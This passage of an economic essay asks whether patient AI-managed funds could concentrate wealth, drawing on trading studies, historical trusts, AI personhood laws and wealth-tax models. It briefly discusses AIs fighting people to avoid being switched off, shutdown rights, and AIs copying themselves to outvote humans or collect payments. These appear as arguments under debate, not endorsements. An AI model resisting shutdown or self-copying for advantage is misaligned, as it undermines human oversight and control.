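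Bad bet sizing was part of the problem. The later agents typically borrowed enough to bet five times their stake, however volatile the market was. For a given expected return, the bet size set by the Kelly rule falls to a quarter when volatility doubles. The agents' losses are therefore better evidence of how their owners and designers set them up than of how well AI can forecast.

### Tests on past prices

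In July 2026, JPMorgan reported the results of testing eight AI agents on past market prices, known as a back-test. The agents used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to decide what state the economy was in, such as stagflation, and divided money between assets accordingly. All eight beat both the bank's own rules-based model and a portfolio of 60 per cent shares and 40 per cent bonds, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Says Its AI Investors Beat Traditional Portfolios in Tests*. The best one also fluctuated less in value than the 60/40 portfolio, according to EMARKETER's *JPMorgan’s AI agents outperformed traditional investment portfolios in a simulation*.

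The best agent beat the 60/40 portfolio by 0.7 percentage points a year. If everyone else held that portfolio and saved at the same rate, an AI fund with this lead would take roughly 700 years to go from 1 per cent of all wealth to half. The eight successes are also weaker evidence than eight independent ones would be, because the agents used models from only two companies and were tested on the same period of market history.

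Back-tests can overstate a language model's trading skill because its training text may cover the period being tested. Text written in 2025, for example, describes how shares crashed in March 2020 and soon recovered. If a model trained on that text buys shares in a simulated March 2020, it may be using memorised information about the recovery. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested for this kind of memory by asking GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. It got the direction right 75 per cent of the time, whereas always guessing the more common direction would have been right 53 per cent of the time.

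A back-test can also overstate returns by mishandling the timing of news. Suppose a company announces good results at 16:05, five minutes after the market closes. A back-test that matches news to prices by date lets an agent buy at that day's closing price, which was set before the news came out. Wang tested a simple rule that bought shares after good news and bet against them after bad news. The rule earned 0.32 per cent per trade when news was matched to prices by date, but lost 0.07 per cent when it had to wait until the next morning, as a real trader would.

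Wang then ran six AI models through three periods: the crash and recovery of 2020, the falling market of 2022, and most of 2026. Wang hid the companies' names and the dates in some runs, and in every run showed the models news only after its publication. For each of 91 runs, Wang calculated *alpha*, the return left after subtracting what the model earned by holding the market or favouring common types of share, such as those of fast-growing companies. No run had an alpha clearly different from zero. The average was −2.3 per cent a year, and the models' trades did about as well as trades in random shares from the same industries.

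Even a large advantage might not have shown up in a single run, because an alpha below about 14 per cent a year could not have been distinguished from luck. The average over all the runs is much more informative, and it suggests that these models had little skill. But they were small or mid-sized, and stronger ones might do better. In the 2020 crash, the agents held 69 per cent of their money in shares at the peak, 14 per cent at the bottom, and only 42 per cent after most of the recovery.

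The agents were much better at following instructions. Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep 30 per cent in cash when markets looked risky, and its average holding of shares fell by 30 percentage points. Owners can apparently control how much risk such an agent takes more easily than they can make it pick good shares.

### Who wins on prediction markets

Automated traders have done best on prediction markets, where people bet on elections, sport and other events. Polymarket, one of the largest, publishes every account's trades. In *Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains*, Silverman, Popper and Patino analysed about two million accounts active since the start of 2025. As a group, bots made $131 million and everyone else lost the same amount. Most of the profit went to 823 accounts that made more than $100,000 each, and most bots lost money.

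In this analysis, a "bot" is any account that averaged at least 50 trades on the days it traded, or made at least 1,000 trades in all. Many of these bots may be simple programs that make no forecasts. For example, if a claim that pays $1 when a team wins costs 48 cents, and one that pays $1 when it doesn't costs 50 cents, a program can buy both for 98 cents and collect $1 whatever the result. *Prediction Markets Are Turning Into a Bot Playground* (Chepkova, 2026) reports that traders who exploited inconsistent prices made about $40 million on Polymarket in a year.

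A study of 222 million trades by the finance professor Joshua Della Vedova, whose definition of a bot Silverman and colleagues used, found that bots made money without forecasting better than casual traders. According to Quantpedia's summary, *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?*, bots picked the right side 49.9 per cent of the time and made $133 million, while casual traders picked it 51.3 per cent of the time and lost money. Bots bought earlier, on average more than eight days before the outcome was known, compared with about three days for casual traders.

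For example, a trader who pays 50 cents for claims that pay $1 if correct, and is right 55 per cent of the time, makes 10 per cent on average. A trader who waits until the outcome looks clearer and pays 85 cents loses about 6 per cent on average, even though she is right 80 per cent of the time.

Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, also find that successful traders on Polymarket tend to name a price and wait for others to accept it, while unsuccessful ones tend to accept the price on offer. The top 1 per cent of profitable users made 76.5 per cent of the profits. Traders who did well one month were only somewhat likely to do well the next, and the researchers warn that even this pattern might not reflect skill.

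*Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett 2026) examined 41.6 million trades on Kalshi and found that people bet too much on "yes" in markets where the answer was usually "no". Professional traders profited by taking the other side, which made up for their losses to better-informed customers.

*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) groups the users of Kalshi's election markets by how often they traded.

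| Number of trades | Share of users | Share of trading | Gain or loss per $100 traded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | −$55.90 |
| 2–10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | −$9.60 |
| 11–100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | −$9.50 |
| 101–5,000 | 5.1% | 14.6% | −$1.60 |
| Over 5,000 | 0.2% | 78.7% | +$1.50 |

These figures don't measure what share of the money the busiest traders own. Someone who buys and sells with the same $1,000 a hundred times accounts for at least $100,000 of trading. On Polymarket, bots have 5 per cent of accounts and do 75 per cent of the trading, according to BeInCrypto's *100,000 Polymarket Accounts Booked Four-Figure Losses Since 2025, Bloomberg Finds*. The bots made all the net profit, but that $131 million is about a seventh of what Numerai manages. If their owners withdraw and spend the winnings, the bots can keep taking most of the profits without holding more wealth.

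### Why an advantage shrinks as it grows

One investor can beat the market only if another does worse than the market, as the economist William Sharpe pointed out in 1991. The market's return is the average of everyone's returns, weighted by wealth. Index holders earn that average, so the other investors as a group must also earn it before costs.

Suppose index holders own 40 per cent of the market and AI traders beat the market by 10 percentage points a year. If the AI traders own 1 per cent of the market, the other investors need to trail it by only about 0.2 points. If the AI traders own 30 per cent, the others must trail the market by 10 points. If they own 54 per cent, the others must trail it by 90 points, which would ruin them within a few years.

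An AI trader's lead over the market average can shrink even when its rivals are not catching up. In the rain market, the AI's wealth grew 0.005 a round faster than its rivals' throughout. Its lead over the market average fell from about 0.005 at first to about 0.001 once it owned half the market, because by then it made up half of the average.

An AI trader's gains slow when its rivals respond. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1980 that prices can't be perfectly accurate if research costs money, because if they were, nobody could earn back the cost of the research. Suppose a fund must spend $5 million a year to study a group of companies. New funds will keep entering until each can earn only about $5 million a year from the prices that are still wrong. If AI lowers the cost to $500,000, more funds will enter and prices will become more accurate, until each fund earns only about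 $500,000 before costs. Cheap AI could therefore make prices more accurate without making AI traders rich, unless one of them had much lower costs or better methods than the rest.

Large orders also move prices against the trader. Wang's simulator uses a common estimate of this cost, the share's daily volatility multiplied by the square root of the order's fraction of daily trading. Suppose an AI finds a share that is 0.5 per cent too cheap, with daily volatility of 2 per cent and daily trading of $100 million. An order for $1 million would cost 0.2 per cent and leave a profit of $3,000. An order for $6.25 million would cost 0.5 per cent and leave no profit. The most profitable order is about $2.8 million, which earns roughly $4,600, and a fund with more money could not earn more from the same opportunity.

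If the AI found 100 such shares every trading day, it would earn about $116 million a year, ignoring the cost of selling. That would add 12 percentage points to the annual growth of a $1 billion fund, 1.2 points for a $10 billion fund and 0.1 points for a $100 billion fund. A discount factor of 0.99 instead of 0.96 adds about 3 points at any size. Forecasting can therefore make a small fund grow quickly, but patience matters more once the fund is large. An AI could earn more from forecasting by finding mispriced assets in more markets than human analysts can cover.

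The Medallion fund is the most striking example of such a limit. Renaissance Technologies, founded by the mathematician James Simons, runs it with statistical computer models. In a 2019 book about the firm, Gregory Zuckerman put the fund's average return between 1988 and 2018 at 66 per cent a year before fees and 39 per cent after. At 39 per cent a year, $100 million would have grown to about $2.7 trillion over those 31 years.

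Medallion instead stayed at around $10 billion, because Renaissance regularly paid out the profits and stopped taking outsiders' money. To stay at that size while earning 39 per cent a year, a fund has to pay out $3.9 billion annually, or 28 per cent of its wealth just before the payment. That payout rate gives the fund a discount factor of 0.72, which makes it far less patient than an ordinary household.

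People who received Medallion's payouts could reinvest them only elsewhere, where they generally earned much less. When Simons died in 2024, *Forbes* estimated his fortune at about $31 billion, or roughly 0.02% of American household wealth.

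## What happened to patient owners in the past

Medallion stayed small because its owners took the profits out. Monasteries, universities and some trusts have had rules that made this difficult, and a few have lasted for centuries, longer than the 149 years the patient fund in the earlier examples would need to own half of all wealth. The Church is the only such institution that ever held a large part of England's wealth, and it did not acquire that wealth by saving.

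### Church land

When William the Conqueror's officials surveyed England in 1086, bishops and abbeys held about a quarter of the land by value. This worried lords because when an ordinary tenant died, the lord collected a payment from the heir, or ran the estate himself if the heir was a child. A monastery never died, so its lord got no such income. Lawyers called such ownership *mortmain*, or "dead hand".

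In 1217 a revision of Magna Carta prohibited transfers of land to religious houses without a licence from the Crown and the feudal lord, according to the encyclopedia entry *Mortmain*. Edward I strengthened the ban in 1279 to stop land passing to "immortal institutions" that the state could not control or tax, according to the introduction to Fordham University's *Statute of Mortmain, 1279*. But the Crown kept granting licences, and the Church continued to acquire land.

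Historians have questioned whether the Church was ever gaining land at a threatening rate. Most estimates of its share of land before the Reformation are between a fifth and a third. Even if its share had risen from a quarter to a third over 450 years, the growth gap would have been less than 0.001 a year. With the patient fund's gap of 0.031, its share would have risen from a quarter to 99 per cent in about 185 years.

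The Church could hold land indefinitely, but it was not patient in the economists' sense, because it spent most of its rents on clergy, buildings, charity and taxes. Much of its new land came from gifts. The mortmain laws may also have slowed its acquisition of land, though nobody can say by how much.

Between 1536 and 1540, Henry VIII's government closed the monasteries and took their land. The monasteries had been unable to sell this land, and the closures created a market for it (Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer, 2021, *The Long-Run Impact of the Dissolution of the English Monasteries*).

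### Peter Thellusson's will

Peter Thellusson, a London merchant banker, behaved more like the patient trader that theorists describe. When he died in 1797, he left modest sums to his family and put the rest, about £600,000, into a trust. His trustees had to reinvest all the income in land until his sons had all died, along with every grandson and grandson's child who was alive or already conceived at his death. The eldest male descendants of his three sons would then divide the estate.

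According to the Scottish Law Commission, lawyers calculated that the trust would grow to more than £19 million if it lasted 70 years and earned 5 per cent a year. The official notes to the *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009* describe the fear at the time that such fortunes might compromise the nation's economic independence or even threaten the Crown's power. Parliament responded with the Accumulations Act of 1800, which limited how long a trust could reinvest its income, in most cases to the founder's lifetime, 21 years after the founder's death, or an heir's childhood.

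The fear was exaggerated. The statistician Robert Giffen later put British national wealth in 1865 at about £6.1 billion, so £19 million would have been about 0.3 per cent of it.

The Act did not apply to Thellusson's own trust, which ran for just under 60 years. The trust was worth little more than £500,000 in 1859. According to Hansard, Lord Lyndhurst told the House of Lords in 1833 that the estate's gross income had been £23,959 in 1803 and was only £24,165 in 1832. Over the previous 12 years, management and the Court of Chancery had absorbed more than half the income.

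Legal costs explain only part of the shortfall, though contemporaries blamed the lawyers. An actuary had predicted that the estate would reach nearly £3.7 million by 1825, according to a member of the Commons whose speech is reported in Hansard. By 1833 law and management had cost £178,827. If the trustees had instead invested that money in equal yearly amounts at 5 per cent, it would have added about £480,000 to the estate. The estate also earned too little at the start, only 4 per cent (£24,000 a year on £600,000). The trustees had to buy land, and the fall in land prices after the Napoleonic wars probably explains some of the rest.

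### Franklin's 200-year plan

Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia in 1790, to lend at 5 per cent to young married craftsmen. He calculated that each fund would grow to £131,000 in 100 years. Each city would then spend £100,000 on public works and lend out the rest for another century, by which time he expected each fund to reach £4,061,000.

Both funds started with about $4,444 and had the same instructions. By 1887 Boston's had grown to $327,799 and Philadelphia's to $70,800, according to Mental Floss's *How a 200-Year-Old Gift From Benjamin Franklin Made Boston and Philadelphia*. That is about 4.5 per cent a year in Boston and 2.9 per cent in Philadelphia. Because the funds were managed differently, Boston's grew 1.6 percentage points faster a year and ended up more than four times as large as Philadelphia's.

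Franklin's instructions also went out of date. Apprenticeship declined, and by 1884 only three people were using Boston's fund for its intended purpose. Disputes followed over who controlled the money. Franklin's heirs sued in 1891, and in 1903 a court ruled that Boston's aldermen had no authority over the fund, according to Swett's *Guide to the Franklin Fund records*. The trade school the city built with the money didn't open until 1908.

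Franklin's two funds together held $6.5 million in 1991, compared with the $36 million he had forecast, according to *Benjamin Franklin's legacy of virtue* (Yenawine 1995). Yenawine faults the managers in both cities for failing to keep the money lent out.

Even with perfect management, the funds would not have grown as a share of the American economy. Reinvesting every cent at 5 per cent for 200 years would have multiplied the money about 17,000-fold, while American national income, before adjusting for inflation, grew about 30,000-fold between 1790 and 1990. Much of that growth came from immigration and new territory, which few economies can repeat, but in any economy a saver's share rises only if their wealth grows faster than the economy as a whole.

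### The Holdeen trusts

Jonathan Holdeen, a New York lawyer, wanted endowments to replace taxes. Between 1945 and 1955 he set up five trusts meant to last 500 to 1,000 years and eventually pay for the government of Pennsylvania. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania described the terms in *Trust of Holdeen* (1979). Under the first trust, a Unitarian association received one five-hundredth of the income in the first year, two five-hundredths in the second, and so on. The trustees reinvested the rest.

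After ten years, a trust of this kind pays out 2 per cent of its income. If it earns 5 per cent a year, the payout is 0.1 per cent of its assets, which corresponds to a discount factor of 0.999. The trust becomes less patient as the payout rises, but over 500 years it would still grow more than 200,000-fold.

The American tax authority fought Holdeen's charitable trusts for decades and lost in 1975, according to a newspaper report quoted in Mises Wire's *The Future of Freedom Fund*. The Unitarians did the trusts more damage by suing for all the income after Holdeen died. They argued that the trusts would eventually absorb all the world's money and give his descendants enormous power. In 1977 a judge ruled that reinvesting income for so long was unreasonable and contrary to public policy, and the state's Supreme Court agreed. The trusts later held more than $20 million and paid the Unitarians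 about $1 million a year. That payout of about 5% a year made them about as patient as a household with a discount factor of 0.95.

Holdeen also left Hartwick College, in New York State, a trust that would mature in 2936. In 1961 the *New York Times* reported that the trust "could ultimately shatter the nation's financial structure". Marginal Revolution's *The magic of compound interest?* (2011) points out that the trust could be enormous by 2936 and still be small relative to the economy. Franklin's figures illustrate the same point.

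### University endowments

Universities have had more success with permanent funds than Franklin or Holdeen. Thomas Piketty collected the returns of about 850 American university endowments from 1980 to 2010 and found that the larger endowments earned higher returns.

| Endowment | Average annual return, after inflation and fees |
|---|---|
| Harvard, Yale and Princeton | 10.2% |
| Over $1 billion | 8.8% |
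| $500 million to $1 billion | 7.8% |
| $100 million to $500 million | 7.1% |
| Under $100 million | 6.2% |

If a fund at the top of this table and one at the bottom both paid out 5 per cent a year, the first would double relative to the second about every 19 years, even though they were equally patient. Piketty noted that Harvard spent nearly $100 million a year on managing its endowment, which was only about 0.3 per cent of the endowment's value. A college with a $10 million endowment could not afford such a team even if it spent the whole fund.

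Large endowments may have lost their advantage since then. Sandeep Dahiya and David Yermack studied nearly 30,000 American non-profit endowments between 2009 and 2016, and found that funds of every size did worse than comparable market investments, with larger funds falling further behind. Piketty's period included years when few investors competed with Yale and Harvard for stakes in private companies, and that benefit may have disappeared once others copied them.

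Like the Church, universities are long-lived but not very patient. *Forever is a Long Time* describes American universities' long-standing custom of spending no more than an endowment's annual earnings. Many now pay out 4 or 5 per cent of the endowment's value each year. A payout of 5 per cent corresponds to a discount factor of 0.95, slightly lower than that of the impatient households in the earlier examples. If a fund earns 8 per cent, pays 1 per cent in fees and 5 per cent to its university, and prices rise by 3 per cent, it loses about 1 per cent of its purchasing power in a year.

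Donations make up for some of this, but Harvard's endowment was still about $57 billion in 2025, nearly four centuries after the university was founded. That was roughly 0.03 per cent of American household wealth.

### Patience and returns among households

An institution's patience can only be inferred from its spending, but a 2020 study by Thomas Epper, Ernst Fehr and colleagues measured patience directly in individuals. About 3,600 Danes in their thirties and early forties chose between real payments at different dates, and the researchers compared their choices with official records of their wealth. The most patient third ranked about six or seven percentiles higher in wealth than the least patient third. A gap of that size means that most of the patient group were not rich, but it persisted over 15 years of records and remained large after the researchers allowed for income, education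 and parents' wealth.

The study does not prove that patience caused the difference. People who are short of cash may take a payment now because they need it, so low wealth can make them look impatient. The researchers tried to account for this, but no experiment varied people's patience. The result supports the direction of Becker's prediction but gives no sign that patient households are close to owning everything.

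Returns also differ between households. In another 2020 study, Andreas Fagereng, Luigi Guiso and colleagues used 12 years of tax records covering the whole Norwegian population. Average returns at the 90th percentile of wealth were 18 percentage points a year higher than at the 10th before tax, and 10 points higher after tax. Some people earned higher returns year after year, even compared with others who held the same types of asset.

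This gap reflects more than investment skill. Someone with $20,000 in assets and a $60,000 loan at 5 per cent pays interest equal to 15 per cent of her assets each year, however well she invests. Rich Norwegians also own more private businesses, which are risky and hard to value. But the gap's persistence matters for market selection, because a permanent difference in returns keeps compounding rather than only changing who is rich this year.

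The most direct evidence that worse traders lose money comes from Taiwan. Brad Barber, Terrance Odean and colleagues used the complete record of trades on its stock market from 1995 to 1999. Individual investors lost 3.8 percentage points of return a year by trading, while institutions gained 1.5 points. If both groups had otherwise saved at the same rate, institutions starting with 1 per cent of the market would have owned half of it after about 87 years with that 5.3-point gap.

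Commissions and a transaction tax accounted for about two thirds of this loss by individuals, and bad choices of what and when to trade accounted for the rest, about 1.3 percentage points a year. Taiwanese investors traded far more than people in most countries, so losses elsewhere are probably smaller. Despite their losses, individuals still did more than half of the trading in Taiwan in 2021, partly because people with wages can keep bringing new money to the market.

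### What broke up patient fortunes

The table converts the main causes into approximate annual losses. For comparison, the patient fund's advantage was about 3.1 per cent a year.

| Cause | Example | Approximate loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Heirs | Three children share the fortune equally every 30 years | 3.7% for each heir |
| Fees and litigation | Thellusson's estate, 1821–32 | 2.2% |
| Taxation | A 40% tax at death, every 30 years | 1.7% |
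| Taxation | An 80% tax at death, every 30 years | 5.4% |
| Seizure and war | A 1% chance each year of losing everything | 1% on average |
| Law against accumulation | A trust earning 4% must pay out all its income | 4% |

Christiano cites several of these causes to explain why patient investors have not come to own most wealth. Some of them would affect an AI-managed fund much more than others.

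**Heirs.** Cornelius Vanderbilt left about $100 million in 1877, and his son William doubled it within eight years. Later generations spent heavily on mansions. When 120 descendants met in 1973, none was a millionaire, according to a history by one of them, Arthur Vanderbilt. Some governments have forced families to divide their wealth. Under the French Civil Code of 1804, a parent with three children could leave only a quarter of the estate as they wished (Daunton 2021). The children shared the rest equally, so a favourite could receive at most half.

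Although an AI manager has no heirs, the people who own its fund do. A trust can stop those heirs from withdrawing money, as Thellusson's did, but this gives them a reason to challenge the trust in court. The number of heirs also grows over time. According to Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, the law professor Lawrence Waggoner calculated that a typical family trust might have more than 100,000 beneficiaries after 325 years.

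AI could remove much of the cost of managing a trust. Franklin's managers forgot to lend out idle money, which an AI would not do, and an AI could run for centuries without changing staff. Litigation would remain, because the disputes over the Thellusson, Franklin and Holdeen trusts were mainly about who had the right to the money. Bad instructions could also do as much harm as before. An AI that had to buy land at any price, or lend only to apprentices, would have done little better than the human trustees.

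**Taxation.** Britain's top rate of estate duty rose from 8 per cent in 1894 to 40 per cent in 1919 and 80 per cent in 1949. The richest 1 per cent's share of personal wealth fell from about two thirds before the First World War to about a fifth by 1980. Taxes were only one cause of this fall, along with war, inflation and the spread of home ownership. A perpetual fund does not pay estate duty itself, although its owners' heirs may have to withdraw money to pay theirs. Taxes on income or wealth would slow the fund's growth whether a person or an AI managed it.

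**Seizure and war.** A fund with a 1 per cent chance of seizure each year has only about a 22 per cent chance of lasting the 149 years that the patient fund needs. AI offers little protection, since governments control the registers that record who owns land and shares. *Perhaps the many failed philanthropies were not meant to be permanent?*, a forum comment disputing Trammell's more hopeful view of long-lived charities, calls it very plausible that larger funds run a greater risk. Henry VIII, for example, gained far more from closing the monasteries than he could have from robbing the poor.

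Dangers that threaten all owners equally do not put patient owners at a disadvantage. Marginal Revolution suggests that the risk of catastrophe could even help them, because investors who keep saving despite the risk earn higher returns if the world survives.

**Laws against accumulation.** A trust that had to pay out all its income after 21 years would get little benefit from patience. If it started with 1 per cent of all wealth and kept the annual growth gap of 0.031 for those 21 years, it would reach only about 1.9 per cent. An AI manager could not avoid such a limit by investing better, but the owners might avoid it by choosing another legal form. The English rule, for instance, did not cover trusts set up by companies.

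South Africa never limited accumulation, and the Scottish Law Commission found no sign that this had harmed the country. So the other causes may be enough to stop most trusts from taking over. They might not stop a fund that had low costs, paid no tax at death and could keep its owners' heirs from withdrawing money. But lawmakers might restrict such a fund before it became large. Parliament passed the Accumulations Act three years after Thellusson's death, when his trust held less than a thousandth of the nation's wealth.

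## Ownership rules, taxes and spending requirements

Parliament could stop most imitators of Peter Thellusson with a single rule because they needed a trust for their plans, but an AI-managed fortune might belong to a person, a trust, a company or perhaps one day the AI itself. Lawmakers could restrict who owns such a fortune, tax it, make its owners spend some of it, or build up a publicly owned fortune to rival it.

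### Who may own property

Wherever lawmakers or courts have settled the question, an AI system is property, so it cannot own anything itself. In July 2022, Idaho became the first American state to rule out legal personhood for AI, and Utah followed in January 2024 (*Legal Personhood of Potential People*). Both laws stop courts, agencies and lawmakers from recognising AI, animals or nature as legal persons (Liebman, 2026, *Legislating Nonpersonhood*). By 2026, at least four states had such bans (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026, *The Rights Monster*). A Kentucky legislator has proposed another, which would also stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

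But a company is a legal person, so an AI could control assets by running the company that owns them. In a 2014 article on "independently wealthy software", the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that someone could set up a limited liability company, bind it to follow a program's decisions, and then leave it with no human members. Other lawyers doubt this would work, because state laws generally require a company without members to close. According to Government Technology, Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, has said that an AI probably couldn't start such a company there because the rules assume that people are involved. But in an opinion article, Patibanda-Sanchez and Nay, the founder of a legal AI firm, recall Nay's earlier argument that several states have no law clearly preventing an AI from operating a company alone (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026).

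Delaware may soon permit something close to this. A draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware House of Representatives, 2026), would create "artificial intelligence companies", each managed by an AI agent for a single owner who receives the profits. The owner could be a person or another Delaware business, though only businesses could take part in the initial trial. If the AI company had enough capital, its owner would usually not be liable for what the AI did. Nobody had introduced the bill in the legislature by 19 November, according to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026).

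Under the draft, an AI company could last forever and have any lawful purpose except banking. Either the AI or the owner could decide when to pay out profits, so an owner could let the AI decide how patient the company is as well as run its business. The trial would last 30 months, which is too short for this to matter much. Over that time, a discount factor of 0.99 instead of 0.96 raises a fund's wealth relative to its rivals' by about 8 per cent.

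Supporters argue in Fortune (2026) that a company structure makes an AI's conduct traceable and gives injured people someone to sue. But Quinn points out that many of the records companies gave the state during the trial would be exempt from public disclosure. In October the chairman of the House Oversight Committee asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

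Argentina's president, Javier Milei, sent the Senate a similar proposal in May, as PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026) reports. The bill calls these companies "non-human corporations", but they would still need a human legal representative and a human founder with unlimited liability, according to Stanciuc's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026). Critics quoted in ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) fear that the bill would nonetheless let people escape responsibility.

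### The debate over rights for AIs

The Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs be people too* distinguishes "thin" personhood, mainly the right to own property, make contracts and go to court, from "thick" personhood, which includes political rights. An AI would need only the thin version to become a patient owner.

Hoel, a neuroscientist, and Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's president, oppose both versions. They argue that people have rights because they are lasting, conscious individuals, and that current AI systems are probably not conscious. Their objection to thin personhood does not depend on this argument. American companies can spend money to influence elections, so an AI running one could do the same to gain further rights. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, adds that if AIs got the vote, they could outvote humans by copying themselves. Both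 want natural persons to keep control over every AI system.

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein support limited economic rights for future AIs to make people safer. They argue that an AI has little to lose by fighting people if it can own nothing and they can switch it off at will, and that letting it trade and keep what it earns would give it a reason to keep the peace. This argument conflicts with attempts to stop AIs from becoming rich, since an AI that may keep very little also has little to lose. A tax on both AI and human owners would conflict less, because AIs could still gain from trade.

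Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, address the separate worry that rights would stop people from shutting down a dangerous AI. They argue that American law could allow a reversible shutdown that stored the system's weights and current state, even if the AI had a right to go on existing. They do not favour such rights for today's systems. An off-switch would help against an AI that became dangerous, but having one would not justify using it on an AI that saved patiently and broke no laws. If people suspended an AI without taking away its shares, its wealth would keep growing, since it would be spending nothing.

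Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank asks who would pay for the harm that AI companies cause, in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). Because AI companies cost almost nothing to create, an owner can divide one business among many of them. Suppose a firm with $10 million runs 100 AI agents, and one agent causes $10 million of damage, which the firm can pay in full. If the owner had split the same $10 million equally among 100 companies, one for each agent, the victims could collect only $100,000.

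Zucca would add together the liability of all companies under common control. He would also make developers pay for defects in their models, because many companies may run on the same model and fail together. His argument is about the cost of accidents, but weak liability rules would also help AI-run companies outgrow others, because investors who don't bear the full cost of failures earn higher returns.

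### What a ban on AI ownership would change

Even if every country banned AIs from owning property, an AI could still manage most of the world's wealth for human owners. The patient fund in the earlier examples grows from 1 per cent of the market to half in 149 years because it spends less than its rivals, and it takes the same time whoever legally owns it. If a thousand families own the fund and leave their money in it, a ban on AI ownership only ensures that the wealth belongs to those families.

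A ban would still have some effect, because human owners can change their minds. If they withdrew 2 per cent of the fund a year instead of 1, the fund would take about 223 years to reach half the market. Owners also die, and their heirs go to court over the money, as the Thellusson, Franklin and Holdeen cases showed. An AI that owned itself would have no heirs to sue it. A ban would therefore preserve heirs' lawsuits, one of the things that broke up patient fortunes in the past, though a well-written trust could make them less effective.

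### A flat tax on wealth

A tax that takes the same percentage of everyone's wealth does not by itself slow the concentration of wealth. Suppose investments earn 5 per cent a year, patient owners spend 1 per cent of their wealth each year, and everyone else spends 4 per cent. Without a tax, the patient owners' wealth grows by 4 per cent a year and everyone else's grows by 1 per cent. With a 2 per cent annual tax, the patient owners' wealth grows by 2 per cent and everyone else's shrinks by 1 per cent. The gap is 3 percentage points in both cases, so private wealth concentrates just as quickly if the government spends the revenue on roads or soldiers.

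The result changes if the government shares out the revenue equally. Suppose the patient owners are 1 per cent of the population and hold a share *x* of all wealth. Their lower spending raises that share by 0.03*x*(1 − *x*) a year. They also pay a share *x* of the tax but get back only 1 per cent of the revenue, so a tax at rate *t* lowers their share by *t*(*x* − 0.01). Their share stops changing when

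0.03*x*(1 − *x*) = *t*(*x* − 0.01).

The table shows where this happens, assuming the tax does not change how much of their wealth people spend. The last column gives the growth of total wealth once shares have settled, in an automated economy where capital earns 10 per cent and nobody earns wages.

| Annual wealth tax | Patient group's final share | Years to go from 1% to half | Final growth of total wealth |
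|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 153 | 9.0% |
| 1% | 67% | 240 | 8.0% |
| 2% | 35% | never | 7.1% |
| 3% | 10% | never | 6.3% |
| 4% | 4% | never | 6.1% |

With a 2 per cent tax, the patient group would end up with a slightly larger share of all wealth than the richest 1 per cent of Americans own now. A tax equal to the growth gap holds the group's share of wealth at the square root of its share of the population, so 1 per cent of people would own 10 per cent of wealth. If the gap were 20 percentage points, as it could be if returns were 50 per cent and people saved fixed shares of their income, the tax would have to be 20 per cent a year to have the same effect.

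The payments would have to go only to humans. If AIs with legal rights could also claim them, an AI could copy itself to collect more, as Hoel fears AIs might do to win votes.

### The cost in growth

Redistribution slows growth in this model because it moves money from people who spend 1 per cent of their wealth to people who spend 4 per cent. Trammell and Patel expect this effect to be larger in an automated economy than today. Growth now comes mainly from better technology, so a lower saving rate eventually leaves an economy smaller than it would have been but doesn't permanently slow its growth. If growth instead comes from machines building more machines, it stays slower for as long as people save less.

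The less patient would not necessarily lose from the tax. Without it, their wealth would grow by 6 per cent a year, the 10 per cent return minus the 4 per cent they spend. With a 3 per cent tax and equal payments, their wealth would eventually grow by 6.3 per cent a year, as fast as the whole economy.

People outside the patient group would eventually be richer still with a 1 per cent tax, because a third of an economy growing by 8 per cent a year eventually exceeds nine tenths of one growing by 6.3 per cent. In this model, the reason to prefer the higher tax is that it limits the patient group's power over everyone else. Anyone who cares only about living standards in the distant future would choose the lower tax.

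A tax on natural resources would avoid this problem, because taxing land doesn't reduce the amount of it. But nobody will want to own a field if the tax on it exceeds the rent it can earn. Trammell and Patel point out that such taxes therefore can't raise more than the resources earn, which they put at about 5 per cent of all income today.

### When people plan around the payments

The shares in the table assume that people save their payments as they save the rest of their money. But a household that expects a payment every year for life has less reason to keep savings of its own. If everyone plans ahead perfectly, has logarithmic utility and cannot borrow against future payments, the less patient sell all their capital and live on the payments, so the patient group ends up owning everything even with a 2 per cent tax. The others still account for about two thirds of consumption, because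 the payments are worth about 2 per cent of total wealth each year and the patient owners spend only about 1 per cent.

This resembles Becker's model, in which impatient households lose their capital but keep their wages. If people could sell their rights to future payments, they could lose those too. Most real households don't plan so precisely, so the actual outcome is probably between the two calculations. A flat tax with equal payments seems to protect against poverty more reliably than it spreads ownership.

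In a note added to their essay in January 2026, Trammell and Patel consider a flat tax on consumption. Such a tax does not discourage saving, because it falls equally on spending today and spending later. They regard it as free of the usual inefficiencies of taxation if capital produces everything at a constant return and the government pays the revenue out equally. But they conclude that wealth would still become completely concentrated, because the tax does not make saving less rewarding for patient owners than for anyone else.

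If people did not plan around the payments, a consumption tax that took half of all spending would hold the patient group at about 68 per cent of wealth, roughly the same as a 1 per cent wealth tax. The consumption tax restrains patient owners only weakly because they spend little of their wealth and so pay little tax. An owner who spends 1 per cent of her wealth pays half a per cent of it in tax, while one who spends 4 per cent pays 2 per cent.

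### Progressive taxes

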